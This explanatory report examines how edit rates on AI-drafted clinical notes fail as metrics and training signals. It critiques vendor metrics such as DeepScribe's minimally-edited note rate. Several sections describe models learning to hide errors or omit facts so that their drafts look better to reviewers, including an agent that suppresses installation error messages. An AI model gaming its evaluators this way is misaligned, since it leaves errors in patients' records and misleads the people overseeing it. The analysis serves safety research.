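# Goodhart effects when edit rates become product metrics or training signals for AI drafting models

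## What an edit rate measures and how a measure fails when it becomes a target

An edit rate measures how much people change text that an AI system has drafted for them. Language models now draft clinical notes, messages to patients, legal text and code, and a professional reviewer checks each draft before it is used. Reviewers edit on a computer, so the software can easily record every change. Companies that build drafting systems use this record to measure how good the product is, and some also train their next model on it. Both uses reasonably assume that a good draft needs little editing. Problems start when a company tries to lower the edit rate itself, because reviewers also leave text alone for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

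### From a recorded visit to a signed note

A patient sees a doctor about a painful knee, and an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical visits, records the conversation. Oberst, Liang and Lipton describe the process in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, a white paper from the scribe company Abridge. A speech-recognition system turns the audio into a transcript, and a second system drafts a note from it. The doctor reads the draft in an editing window, where highlighting a sentence brings up the matching stretch of transcript. She makes any changes she wants and signs the note, which then enters the patient's health record.

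The software holds both the draft it wrote and the note the doctor signed, so it can measure the edits without asking the doctor for anything. Abridge calls this "passive feedback", in contrast to the star ratings and comments that users choose to give. Oberst and colleagues report that the company collects it at every stage of a release, both to gauge how much editing the notes require and to use as a signal for modelling. The comparison covers only the draft and the signed note, so it doesn't take into account what the patient said in the room.

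### Edit cost and edit rate

An edit rate is the amount of change between a draft and its final version, divided by the length of the draft. A common measure of the change is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The unit can be words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

Suppose the draft has these 20 words: "Patient reports left knee pain for two weeks, worse on the stairs. No swelling. Continue metformin 1000 mg twice daily." The doctor changes "left" to "right", adds "or redness" after "swelling" and deletes "the". One substitution, two insertions and one deletion make 4 edits to 20 words, so the edit rate is 20%.

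Other formulas are in use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot of an AI scribe with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis. The vendor divided the number of changed words by the length of the final note, which in the knee example gives 4/21, or 19%. The two formulas differ more when a doctor shortens a draft. Deleting 12 of 20 words gives 60% by the first formula and 150% by the second. An edit rate can also be the share of drafts that reviewers change at all, or change by more than a set amount. In the vendor's figures for 960 notes from the pilot, physicians had changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One could therefore report an edit rate of 9% or 85% for the same notes.

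Every changed word adds one to the edit count, whatever the word means. Changing "left knee" to "right knee" counts as much as deleting "the". Abridge makes the same point about its transcripts. In its worked example, a transcript with 4 errors against a 24-word reference has a word error rate of 0.167, and the company also reports the share of medical terms that the transcript captured (three out of four).

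### What an edit can mean, and what its absence can mean

An edit naturally suggests that the draft contained an error and the reviewer fixed it. Often this is probably correct. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, categorized 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses (a passage could fall into several categories). Only 11.6% involved changes of terminology and 7.2% changes of style, which suggests that edits are not mostly a matter of taste.

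But an edit to clinical content does not necessarily correct an error. When a clinician changes "cramping" to "cramping at night", the draft was at worst incomplete. The team had only the texts, not the audio, so it could not tell why a clinician made a change or whether the draft or the edit was correct.

Finding out why clinicians edit drafts requires asking them. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians. Some edits corrected errors, such as a draft that gave a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Others supported billing or documented the weeks of physical therapy that an insurer requires before it approves an operation. Clinicians softened "it's not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection. Many shortened drafts that they found wordy. Some edits added information that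 the recording didn't contain, such as which arm a rash was on when the patient had only pointed to it.

An unedited draft is harder to interpret than an edited one. The draft may have been correct. The reviewer may have read it and missed an error, leaving a retained error, one that remains after review. Or the reviewer may have signed without reading. All three cases appear in the data as zero edits.

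Review catches many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 narrative review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, since the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Omissions are also common. Physicians in the Davis pilot assessed 356 drafts for errors and reported accidental omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%.

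In the same pilot, the amount of editing depended heavily on the physician. All the physicians used the same scribe, yet the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they assessed a perfect quality score, but still changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the notes for which the vendor had data. Family doctors, who gave some drafts low scores, changed a median of 8.3%. The specialist group was too small to support firm conclusions (three physicians, 21 notes with edit data), but this pattern is the opposite of what one would see if edit rates simply tracked errors. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) argue in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* that a note a clinician accepts word for word may contain an error, and a heavily edited one may be clinically better. They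 would accept the similarity between draft and final note as an indicator of workload, but never of correctness.

### Goodhart's law

People use an edit rate as a proxy for the accuracy of the final note, which is hard to measure. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" when someone tries to use it for control. The popular version, which came later and applies far beyond monetary policy, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

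The slogan is too broad to explain how the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguish four ways this can happen. They concede that their categories do not exactly match Goodhart's original claim. The draft examples below are hypothetical.

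The **regressional** effect occurs because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose a company tests a dozen versions of its scribe, and the average edit rate is 10% while the best version scores 6%. Suppose also that half of the variance between versions comes from accuracy and half from unrelated factors, such as which physicians happened to do the testing. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, the company should expect only half of the winner's four-point lead to reflect accuracy. The winner is still the version most likely to be the most accurate, but it is probably less accurate than its edit rate suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every imperfect proxy has this problem.

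In **extremal Goodhart**, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Between an edit rate of 40% and one of 10%, fewer edits may well go with fewer errors. Near zero, that relationship can fail because drafts that nobody read collect there alongside drafts that needed no correction. A company that pushed edit rates towards zero because lower rates had meant fewer errors in ordinary notes would be relying on a pattern it had never observed in that range.

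**Causal** Goodhart effects occur when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For instance, clear audio might make drafts both accurate and smoothly worded, so the two qualities are correlated. A developer who then improves only the wording will get fewer edits but the same number of errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example involving answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that scores answers may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimising against those scores yields longer answers that are no better.

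**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if a hospital rewards departments for low edit rates, doctors might sign drafts untouched and add their corrections later in a separate addendum. The edit rate would fall, but the doctors would have just as much to correct. A drafting model could in principle also be the second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak for such strategies but says later ones might not be.

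The four often occur together. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, roughly on how often very large gaps occur. For drafts, a very large gap would be a note with a dangerous error and no edits.

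### Reporting, choosing and training

The same edit rate can be under very different amounts of pressure. The pressure is weakest when a vendor reports the number and nobody acts on it. The Davis figures came close to this. The hospital was checking the quality and safety of the drafts before a wider rollout, and it treated the vendor's edit figures as a secondary indicator of quality. Reporting can still do harm, since people may change what they do when they know someone is watching a number, but no one is searching for drafts that score well.

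Choosing product versions by edit rate is a search over a handful of candidates, and the more candidates there are, the more luck the winner has had. If five versions were equally accurate and their edit rates differed only by chance, the best would still look about 1.2 standard deviations better than average. With a hundred versions, it would look about 2.5 standard deviations better. A company can limit this effect by also using other evidence. Abridge, for example, describes blinded comparisons in which clinicians judge notes from the old and new systems side by side before any wider release.

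Training a model on edits is an even stronger form of optimization, because it changes the model itself and can produce drafts that no one would have thought to propose as candidates. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single edit provides data for three kinds of training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given target texts. For the knee patient, the developer would supply the transcript and the signed note, but not the original draft, and adjust the model to make the signed note more probable.

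Preference training marks the edited version as better than the draft. This can help when the reviewer improved the draft without making it ideal, because the model learns the direction of the change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a class of methods that learn directly from such pairs, without first building a separate model to score texts.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and here a draft earns more reward the less users edit it. In the version Misra and colleagues analyse, the developer first fits a model that predicts how much users will edit a draft. The developer then trains the drafting model to write drafts with little predicted editing, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

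Misra and colleagues also cover the middle level of pressure. They train several models from one set of edits, and an algorithm then chooses among them during use, favouring those with the lowest average edit cost while still trying the ones it has little data on. The method explicitly assumes that the more a user has to edit a response, the more deficient it is. An unedited draft therefore has an edit cost of zero, the best possible score, regardless of why the user left it unchanged.

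### Fewer errors, or fewer errors noticed

That assumption would do little harm if reviewers caught a steady share of errors, but there is reason to doubt that they do. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it, and so to miss its errors or follow its bad advice. A conceptual paper by Kirchhoff and colleagues, which reports no new data, lists it among the risks that hospitals should measure when they deploy such systems. A reviewer who has signed two hundred good drafts in a row may well read the next one less closely.

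The detection probability, d, is the chance that a reviewer notices and corrects a given error. Suppose 100 notes contain 20 errors and d is 0.5. Reviewers correct 10 errors and leave 10. A year later, they correct only 5 per 100 notes. The system may have improved and now make 10 errors, leaving 5 uncorrected. Or it may still make 20 while d has fallen to 0.25, leaving 15 uncorrected. If the corrections are of similar length, the edit data are the same in both cases.

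People sometimes interpret falling edit rates as a good sign. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a 2026 controlled trial, reported that the average number of revisions among physicians with AI assistance fell from 1.36 to 1.26, and interpreted this as suggesting that the assistance had not adversely affected documentation. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant, so there may have been no real fall. But even a large and certain fall would not have shown whether there were fewer errors or physicians noticed fewer of them.

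## Why errors that reviewers miss cost a drafting model nothing

When a reviewer misses an error, she doesn't correct it, so it adds nothing to the edit count. Training a model to lower that count therefore does not penalize errors that nobody catches. It can even favour drafts with more of them, if those errors replace ones that reviewers would have noticed.

### Five drafts of one note

Suppose a draft contains several errors. Each has its own detection probability d, and correcting it takes w words. The reviewer also changes s words for style. On average:

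expected edit cost = d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + s

expected retained errors = (1 − d₁) + (1 − d₂) + …

The detection probability, d, has opposite effects in the two formulas. If an error takes 12 words to fix, lowering its d by 0.1 reduces editing by 1.2 words and adds 0.1 retained errors, on average.

In this example, the patient with the painful knee from earlier mentions a penicillin allergy during the visit, and the doctor lowers the metformin dose from 1000 mg to 500 mg. The table compares five drafts of the note. The figures are illustrative, and s is zero throughout.

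| Draft | How it handles the two facts | d for each | Words to fix each | Expected edit cost | Expected retained errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two obvious errors: an allergy to "pencils", a dose of 50,000 mg | 0.9 | 12 | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| B | Two plausible errors: an allergy to sulfa drugs, a dose of 1000 mg | 1/3 | 12 | 8 | 1.33 |
| C | Leaves out both facts | 0.2 | 12 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| D | Marks both as gaps for the doctor to fill in | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
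| E | Gets both right | – | – | 0 | 0 |

If the model can produce E, training it to minimize editing leads to the right result, since E needs no edits and contains no errors. But the model may be unable to produce E, perhaps because the patient mumbled or the microphone missed a sentence. Of the other four drafts, C needs the least editing and leaves the most errors in the record. D leaves no errors but needs more editing than B or C.

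Marking a gap leads to 5 edited words, and an unmarked error leads to an average of 12d, where d is the chance that the doctor catches it. Marking an error therefore reduces editing only if d is above 5/12, or about 0.42. Marking compares even less well when the model has a decent guess. If its guess at the dose is right 60% of the time, guessing leads to an average of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 edited words even if the doctor catches every wrong guess, which is still fewer than 5. Training a model to minimize edited words thus discourages it from admitting uncertainty, even when the reviewers are perfect.

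Style edits can also erase E's lead. Guo and colleagues found in interviews that many clinicians shorten drafts they consider wordy. If the doctor trims five words from E, it gets a penalty of 5 and scores worse than C.

The formulas also show that training pushes hardest against errors that reviewers would usually catch anyway. Removing an error saves d × w words of editing, which is 10.8 words for one of A's obvious errors and 2.4 for one of C's omissions. But removing the omission improves the record more, because it prevents an average of 0.8 retained errors, compared with 0.1 for the obvious error.

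This arithmetic applies to real systems if reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others, the model can affect which kind it makes, and making an error hard to notice is at least sometimes easier than avoiding it.

### Which errors reviewers catch

The value of 1/3 for B comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians edited them out before "sending" the replies.

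Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to stomach flu.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, which puts d between 0.25 and 0.35. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts and only one corrected all four, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

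Medical Economics also reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the physician found the error.

These are small numbers from an artificial setting. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have read less carefully than usual, or more carefully because researchers were watching. The study also gives little support to the first premise, since d was about the same for all four errors.

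Other studies found larger differences. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. This detection rate is close to the 0.9 assumed for A, but it is based on a single error.

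Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured how often a reviewer caught each type of error. A language model rewrote résumés to suit job advertisements, and Takano corrected 60 of the rewrites against a list of the facts in each original. A second model counted unsupported statements before and after her corrections. The original résumés carried no names, but the model invented identity details in six rewrites, and Takano removed all six. She corrected only 54.5% of the plausible new claims, and the same share of cases where the model had dropped a qualifier such as "basic". Takano was the only reviewer, had designed the study, and worked through the list of facts in a fixed order, so a busy professional would probably catch less.

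There is a good argument that d should be low for omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a database. But if the draft omits a controlling precedent, she has nothing to look up and can find the gap only by redoing the research. The review *For the record* predicts the same difficulty with clinical notes.

The data from Biro and colleagues do not support this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians in the Biro study caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, and about the same share of objective errors. They also cite a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and they regard that figure as an optimistic upper bound.

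The 0.2 assumed for C is lower than either figure. Raising it to 1/3 would bring C's expected edit to 8 words, level with B and still below D. At 50.4%, it would be about 12 words, more than D's. Whether omitting a fact scores better than marking it may therefore depend on whether reviewers consult the transcript.

Not every omission is an error. The emergency department audit also found six omissions, and the researchers checked whether physicians had included the same items in their handwritten notes. The physicians had left them out in 21 of 36 comparisons, which suggests that much of the missing material was unimportant. But Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors, so omissions matter even if only some are serious.

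The evidence supports the first premise fairly well for obvious inventions compared with plausible ones, but it is still unclear whether the premise holds for omissions compared with plausible errors.

### What a model can do about detection

The second premise requires little of the model. When the allergy is unclear from the recording, the draft can name the wrong drug, leave the allergy out or mark a gap. Reviewers are more likely to notice some of these outputs than others, and training can make any of them more likely.

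Takano's experiment shows how easily the mix of errors can shift toward ones that are hard to see, even when nobody optimises for them. In another 60 runs, she added rules to the prompt that forbade unsupported additions and upgraded qualifiers. The rules made the résumés far more accurate. Invented identities and dropped qualifiers disappeared, and plausible new claims became much rarer. But those claims, which Takano's own review had caught only about half the time, rose from 58% to about 73% of the remaining errors.

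Removing a fact from a clinical note may take more than deleting one sentence, because the same fact can appear in several places. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in a set of notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. When they tried to remove facts completely, an automated check confirmed success in only 71 of 126 attempts. Often the fact remained elsewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally. A draft can therefore omit a finding from the examination section and still refer to it in the assessment. A careful reader might notice the gap because of that reference, while a hurried reader might take it as a sign that the finding is there.

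A wrong dose may also be harder to notice in a smooth, confident sentence than in a clumsy one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent text makes people more likely to accept a system's mistakes, but found no study that tested this directly. There is thus much better evidence that a model can change the type of errors it makes than that style alone can hide an error.

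### Training for how good the work looks

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a more general form of the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare examples of AI behaviour and the developer trains a model to do what they prefer. They assume that the person comparing sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest, whereas earlier theory assumed that people see everything relevant.

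The person tends to choose the behaviour with the higher expected value, given what they believe happened, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. The developer trains the model as though the person had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the best policy (rule for choosing what to do) under this training is the one whose behaviour looks best to the person, which may not be the one whose behaviour is best.

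In the main example, an AI agent installs software while a person reads the log. A failed installation produces an error message, but the agent can add a short instruction that suppresses such messages. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the person doesn't know whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one, and training favours the instruction that hides it. In simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them normally exactly where the theory predicted.

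Lang and colleagues define two ways such training can go wrong. Both compare the trained policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. The definitions use the overestimation error and the underestimation error, which are how much better and how much worse, on average, the behaviour looks than it is.

**Deceptive inflation** occurs when a policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better than it. Hiding a failed installation is an example.

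**Overjustification** occurs when a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but is truly worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In a clinical note, it might appear as long quotations from the transcript. These would stop the doctor from deleting a surprising but correct finding, but nobody would want to read the note.

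Their theorem compares a policy that only looks best with one that is truly best but does not look it. If the person chooses in the way described above and the same events always produce the same observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second.

The proof is short. For any policy,

overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent value − true value.

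The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error than the best policy, a lower underestimation error, or both.

The same calculation works for the five drafts. A draft's true edit count is the number of words a reviewer who noticed everything would change: 24 for A, B and C, 10 for D and 0 for E. Its apparent count is the expected edit cost. By that measure, C looks 19.2 words better than it is, while D looks exactly as good as it is. If the model can't produce E, C looks like the best draft even though D is better, so choosing C over D is deceptive inflation.

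#### How far a hurried reviewer fits the theorem

A reviewer who catches an error one time in three doesn't observe the same thing every time, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. This matters little when a model is trained directly on edit counts. Lang and colleagues need the condition to show what a developer will infer from people's comparisons. A developer who rewards low edit counts doesn't need to infer anything, because the count is already the measure of how good the draft looks. The equation above holds whether or not the condition is met.

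Preference training compares the draft with the signed note. An error the reviewer missed appears in both, so the comparison doesn't teach the model to avoid it. Supervised fine-tuning on signed notes teaches the model to reproduce any errors that remain in them.

The person in the theorem also lacks information that a doctor has. She cannot see the hidden error message, whereas the doctor was in the room and can usually open the transcript. The doctor lacks time, which a hospital could give her. But the person in the theorem weighs what might have happened out of sight, while a hurried doctor may never ask what the note leaves out. Lang and colleagues call their assumption about human choices optimistic for this sort of reason.

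They also describe an exception in which the person knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, so that apparent and true value are equal on average. This would help with ratings, because a doctor who knew that a scribe left out one allergy in five could give all its notes a lower score. It wouldn't help much with edits, because she would still have to find out which allergy, if any, was missing from a particular note. An edit can record only what the reviewer found, so it carries less information than a rating from someone who knows how often the scribe makes mistakes.

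Finally, the theorem describes the best possible policy after unlimited feedback. Real training stops well before that, so the theorem shows which way training pushes a model but gives little indication of how far a particular product will move.

#### No intent needed

Lang and colleagues use "deception" to mean the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" for some purpose other than the truth. A model can be deceptive under this definition without intending, in any human sense, to mislead its reviewer.

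Suppose a model sometimes leaves allergies out of its draft notes for no particular reason, and doctors edit those notes slightly less than notes with garbled allergies. Training to reduce edits then makes omissions more common. This can happen even if the model has no concept of a reviewer, and an engineer who inspected it for a plan to deceive anyone might find nothing.

### Hiding an error and avoiding it

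The third premise is the weakest. The software example assumes it, because the agent can suppress an error message with a few characters but cannot guarantee that the installation will succeed. The drafting example also assumes it whenever E is out of reach. Neither example tests whether hiding errors is easier for a drafting model.

Penalising edits does reward avoiding errors more than hiding them. Correcting one of A's obvious errors saves 10.8 words of editing, while turning it into an omission saves 8.4. If both were equally easy to learn, training would favour the correction. But hiding the error earns 78% of the same reward, so it wouldn't have to be much easier to learn for training to favour it instead. Once the fact is omitted, restoring it saves only another 2.4 words, so the training pressure to restore it is weak.

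Some evidence suggests that avoiding errors can be easy. The rules in Takano's prompt cut unsupported statements from 6.80 to 0.92 per résumé. The rewrites still contained 99.2% of the original facts, so the model had not become more accurate by leaving facts out. A developer who trained such a model on edits might find that most of the improvement came from real corrections.

But the source in that experiment was a complete text. A scribe works from a recording, which can lack a fact the note needs, as when a patient points to an arm without saying which one. Training can't recover that fact from the recording. The model can only guess, leave it out or mark the gap, and marking the gap leads to the most edits unless reviewers are quite vigilant. Even with complete sources and the rules, half of Takano's rewrites contained at least one unsupported statement.

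The premise is therefore probably false for many errors and true for some. Training on edits would probably remove the easily avoidable errors first, making drafts more accurate. The remaining errors would be hard to avoid, and making them less noticeable may be the easiest way to reduce edits. This is an inference from the incentives. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, but those evaluators were not professionals editing drafts for their own use.

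### Attention as drafts improve

The five-draft example holds d fixed, but reviewers may read less closely as a system gets better. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their simulation, where seeing mostly sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. The study could not test this idea because every physician saw the same 14 sound drafts and four faulty ones.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians, gives some indirect support to the idea that people check drafts less as the system writing them becomes more accurate. Clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported checking 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had previously come across errors checked more completely. A more accurate system would presumably raise trust and show clinicians fewer errors, which suggests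 they would check less. But a correlation across clinicians doesn't show that any one of them changes over time. The survey also notes that experienced users may sensibly concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong.

An experiment with radiologists shows how strongly experts can follow a system they rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the first ten made the radiologists more trusting. The radiologists also weren't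 editing text.

If d does fall, the drop can cancel out a modest improvement in the drafts. Suppose 100 notes contain 20 errors and d is 1/3. Reviewers correct 6.7 errors and leave 13.3. A new version makes only 15 errors, but reviewers relax and d drops to 0.1, so they correct 1.5 errors and leave 13.5. The drafts have improved and corrections have fallen by 78%, but the signed notes contain slightly more errors.

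This effect is limited because the signed notes cannot retain more errors than the drafts contained. If the new version made only 10 errors per 100 notes, the signed notes would have fewer errors than before even if nobody read the drafts. Falling vigilance is therefore mainly a danger when reviewers become much less careful after a small improvement in the system.

It also changes what further training rewards. A lower d reduces the expected number of words edited for every unmarked error, while a marked gap still takes five words to fill in. If d for A's obvious errors fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the expected edits would be 9.6 words for A and still 10 for D. Training on edits would then favour a note that recorded an allergy to pencils over one that asked the doctor which drug the patient had mentioned.

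## DeepScribe's minimally-edited note rate and other vendor metrics

DeepScribe, a San Francisco company that sells an AI scribe, treats light editing as one sign of a good note. The company's paper *DeepScore* (Oleson, 2024) describes six measures of note quality, which DeepScribe averages into a single score. Five compare notes or transcripts with a reference. The sixth, the minimally-edited note rate, depends on how much customers edit their drafts. The rate was 95.0% for about 135,900 notes from January to June 2024.

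### A rule that counts only substitutions

A note counts as minimally edited if the clinician substituted fewer than 10% of its words. DeepScribe also tracks the words that clinicians add and delete, but neither affects the rate. Oleson considers these edits less reliable as evidence about the draft because clinicians may add things unrelated to the visit or delete relevant content "for unknown reasons".

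This concern is reasonable, and clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues described both kinds of edit. But clinicians usually repair an omission by adding words, so the rule ignores most of these repairs. DeepScribe's own audit of 100 test notes suggests that omissions are a bigger problem than errors. The drafts left out 9.8% of the key facts, while 3.8% of the facts they included were wrong.

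The table applies the rule to a 400-word draft, which passes with up to 39 substituted words. The cases are hypothetical.

| What the physician does | Words substituted | Minimally edited? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a tenfold overdose and rewords 38 other words | 39 (9.75%) | Yes |
| Adds 150 words that the draft should have contained | 0 | Yes |
| Deletes a 100-word account of an examination that never happened | 0 | Yes |
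| Signs without reading and leaves a wrong dose in the note | 0 | Yes |
| Rewords 40 words of a correct draft to suit her style | 40 (10%) | No |

The only note that fails is the one with a correct draft.

How much this matters depends on how clinicians edit. In the notes that Guo and colleagues analysed at Irvine, 855 of 1,804 word-level edits were replacements, so a rule that counts only replacements would have left out the other 53%.

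*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 drafts from another company's scribe with the notes that doctors at a Melbourne emergency department entered in the hospital record. Doctors added 18,140 words to the drafts' total of about 44,500 and deleted 2,274. They deleted six words or fewer in at least three quarters of the notes. Substituting a word means removing the old one, so nearly all of these notes would count as minimally edited under DeepScribe's rule, even though the median note in the study gained 50 words.

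According to an automated check with a language model, 722 of the 872 added passages (83%) contained information that was already in the transcript. Ignoring additions in this department would therefore mostly have meant ignoring information that the scribe had recorded but left out of the note. A good draft might also have left out some of those facts, though. The study covered one hospital and one product, and the vendor is among the researchers' listed affiliations.

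### How much the composite score rewards light editing

DeepScore is the unweighted average of the six measures.

| Measure | Result | Notes in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Facts free of major or critical defects | 95.9% | 100 |
| Facts free of critical defects | 100.0% | 100 |
| Key facts captured | 90.2% | 100 |
| Captured facts that are accurate | 96.2% | 100 |
| Minimally edited notes | 95.0% | about 135,900 |
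| Medical terms transcribed correctly | 95.3% | 10 |
| **DeepScore** | **95.4%** | |

Each measure contributes one sixth of DeepScore, so a five-point rise in minimally edited notes adds 0.83 of a point, the same as a five-point rise in factual accuracy. In practice, inaccuracy lowers the score somewhat more than this, because a serious inaccuracy also lowers the first measure in the table. But a company could still raise the score while its notes got worse. Suppose a new version increases minimally edited notes from 95.0% to 99.0%, while accuracy falls from 96.2% to 94.2% and facts free of major defects fall from 95.9% to 94.9%. DeepScore would rise from 95.4% to 95.6%.

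Nothing like this happened in the published figures. The other five measures average 95.5%, so including the edit rate slightly lowered the score. The risk would come from using DeepScore to choose between versions of the product, and Oleson does present it as a guide to continuous improvement. He acknowledges that equal weights are a subjective choice and that the score has had little validation. He also warns that heavy editing may reflect a clinician's taste rather than errors, but he doesn't mention that light editing may reflect inattention.

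Two of the audited measures also seem to conflict. By Oleson's definitions, every missing key fact is a major or critical defect, and the drafts were missing 9.8% of key facts. Yet only 4.1% of facts had a major or critical defect. Both figures can be right only if they are percentages of different sets of facts.

### What DeepScribe tells customers

Oleson classifies the edit rate as a measure of "user acceptance" and calls it indirect. In its marketing, DeepScribe claims more for edit data. In February 2024, the company announced a dashboard that shows hospital administrators the edits per 100 notes and a "Trust Score", which ranks users by their average edit distance. It described the score as reflecting the "trustworthiness and accuracy" of notes (DeepScribe, 2024). On its 2025 web page *Trust & Safety*, the company still offered both numbers and said the Trust Score reflected accuracy.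 An edit distance normally includes the additions and deletions that Oleson considers unreliable.

Ranking users this way can put the safer clinic last. Suppose two clinics receive identical drafts with 20 errors per 100 notes. Doctors at the first clinic catch 6 errors and doctors at the second catch 18. If the corrections are similar in length and less editing means a better rank, the first clinic gets the higher Trust Score, even though its signed notes still contain 14 errors per 100 notes, compared with 2 at the second clinic. The announcement also offered customers audits by DeepScribe's own reviewers, which could reveal the difference.

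DeepScribe's more recent marketing gives a figure even closer to 100%: as of May 2026, its product page, *AI Clinical Documentation Software*, advertises a "99.92% note approval rating" without defining approval. If signing a note counts as approval, the rating would include any notes that clinicians signed without reading. Another DeepScribe page, *AI medical scribe built for value-based care*, lists the same rating beside a "clinical defect-free rate" of 95.3%. If both are percentages of notes, clinicians approved at least 4.6% of notes despite a defect in the draft. But DeepScribe's 2024 paper counted defects per fact, so the two figures may not be comparable.

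The product page also gives a "chart closure time" of 1.6 minutes. At the 238 words a minute that Akhlaghi and colleagues assume, a doctor could read about 380 words once in that time, without changing anything or consulting the transcript. That may be enough for a short note (the median draft in Melbourne had 168 words), but it is not quite enough to read the 400-word draft in the table.

DeepScribe still uses the minimally-edited note rate as a selling point. In June 2026, *DeepScore*, its promotional page for the paper, still gave the 2024 figures. The company also advises buyers there to ask every vendor how it measures quality, which is good advice, though the answers may be hard to compare. At the University of California, Davis, the vendor's formula counted additions and deletions as well as substitutions, and by that measure physicians changed less than 10% of the words in somewhat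 more than half of the notes. DeepScribe's much higher figure, 95.0%, was calculated so differently that comparing the two reveals little about which scribe is more accurate.

### Edits and errors in the Davis pilot

The Davis pilot used Abridge's scribe, according to UC Davis Health's *AI notetaking pilot successful, program opens to next physician group* (2024). The pilot is useful here because the hospital collected both edit data and physicians' reports of errors, though from different samples.

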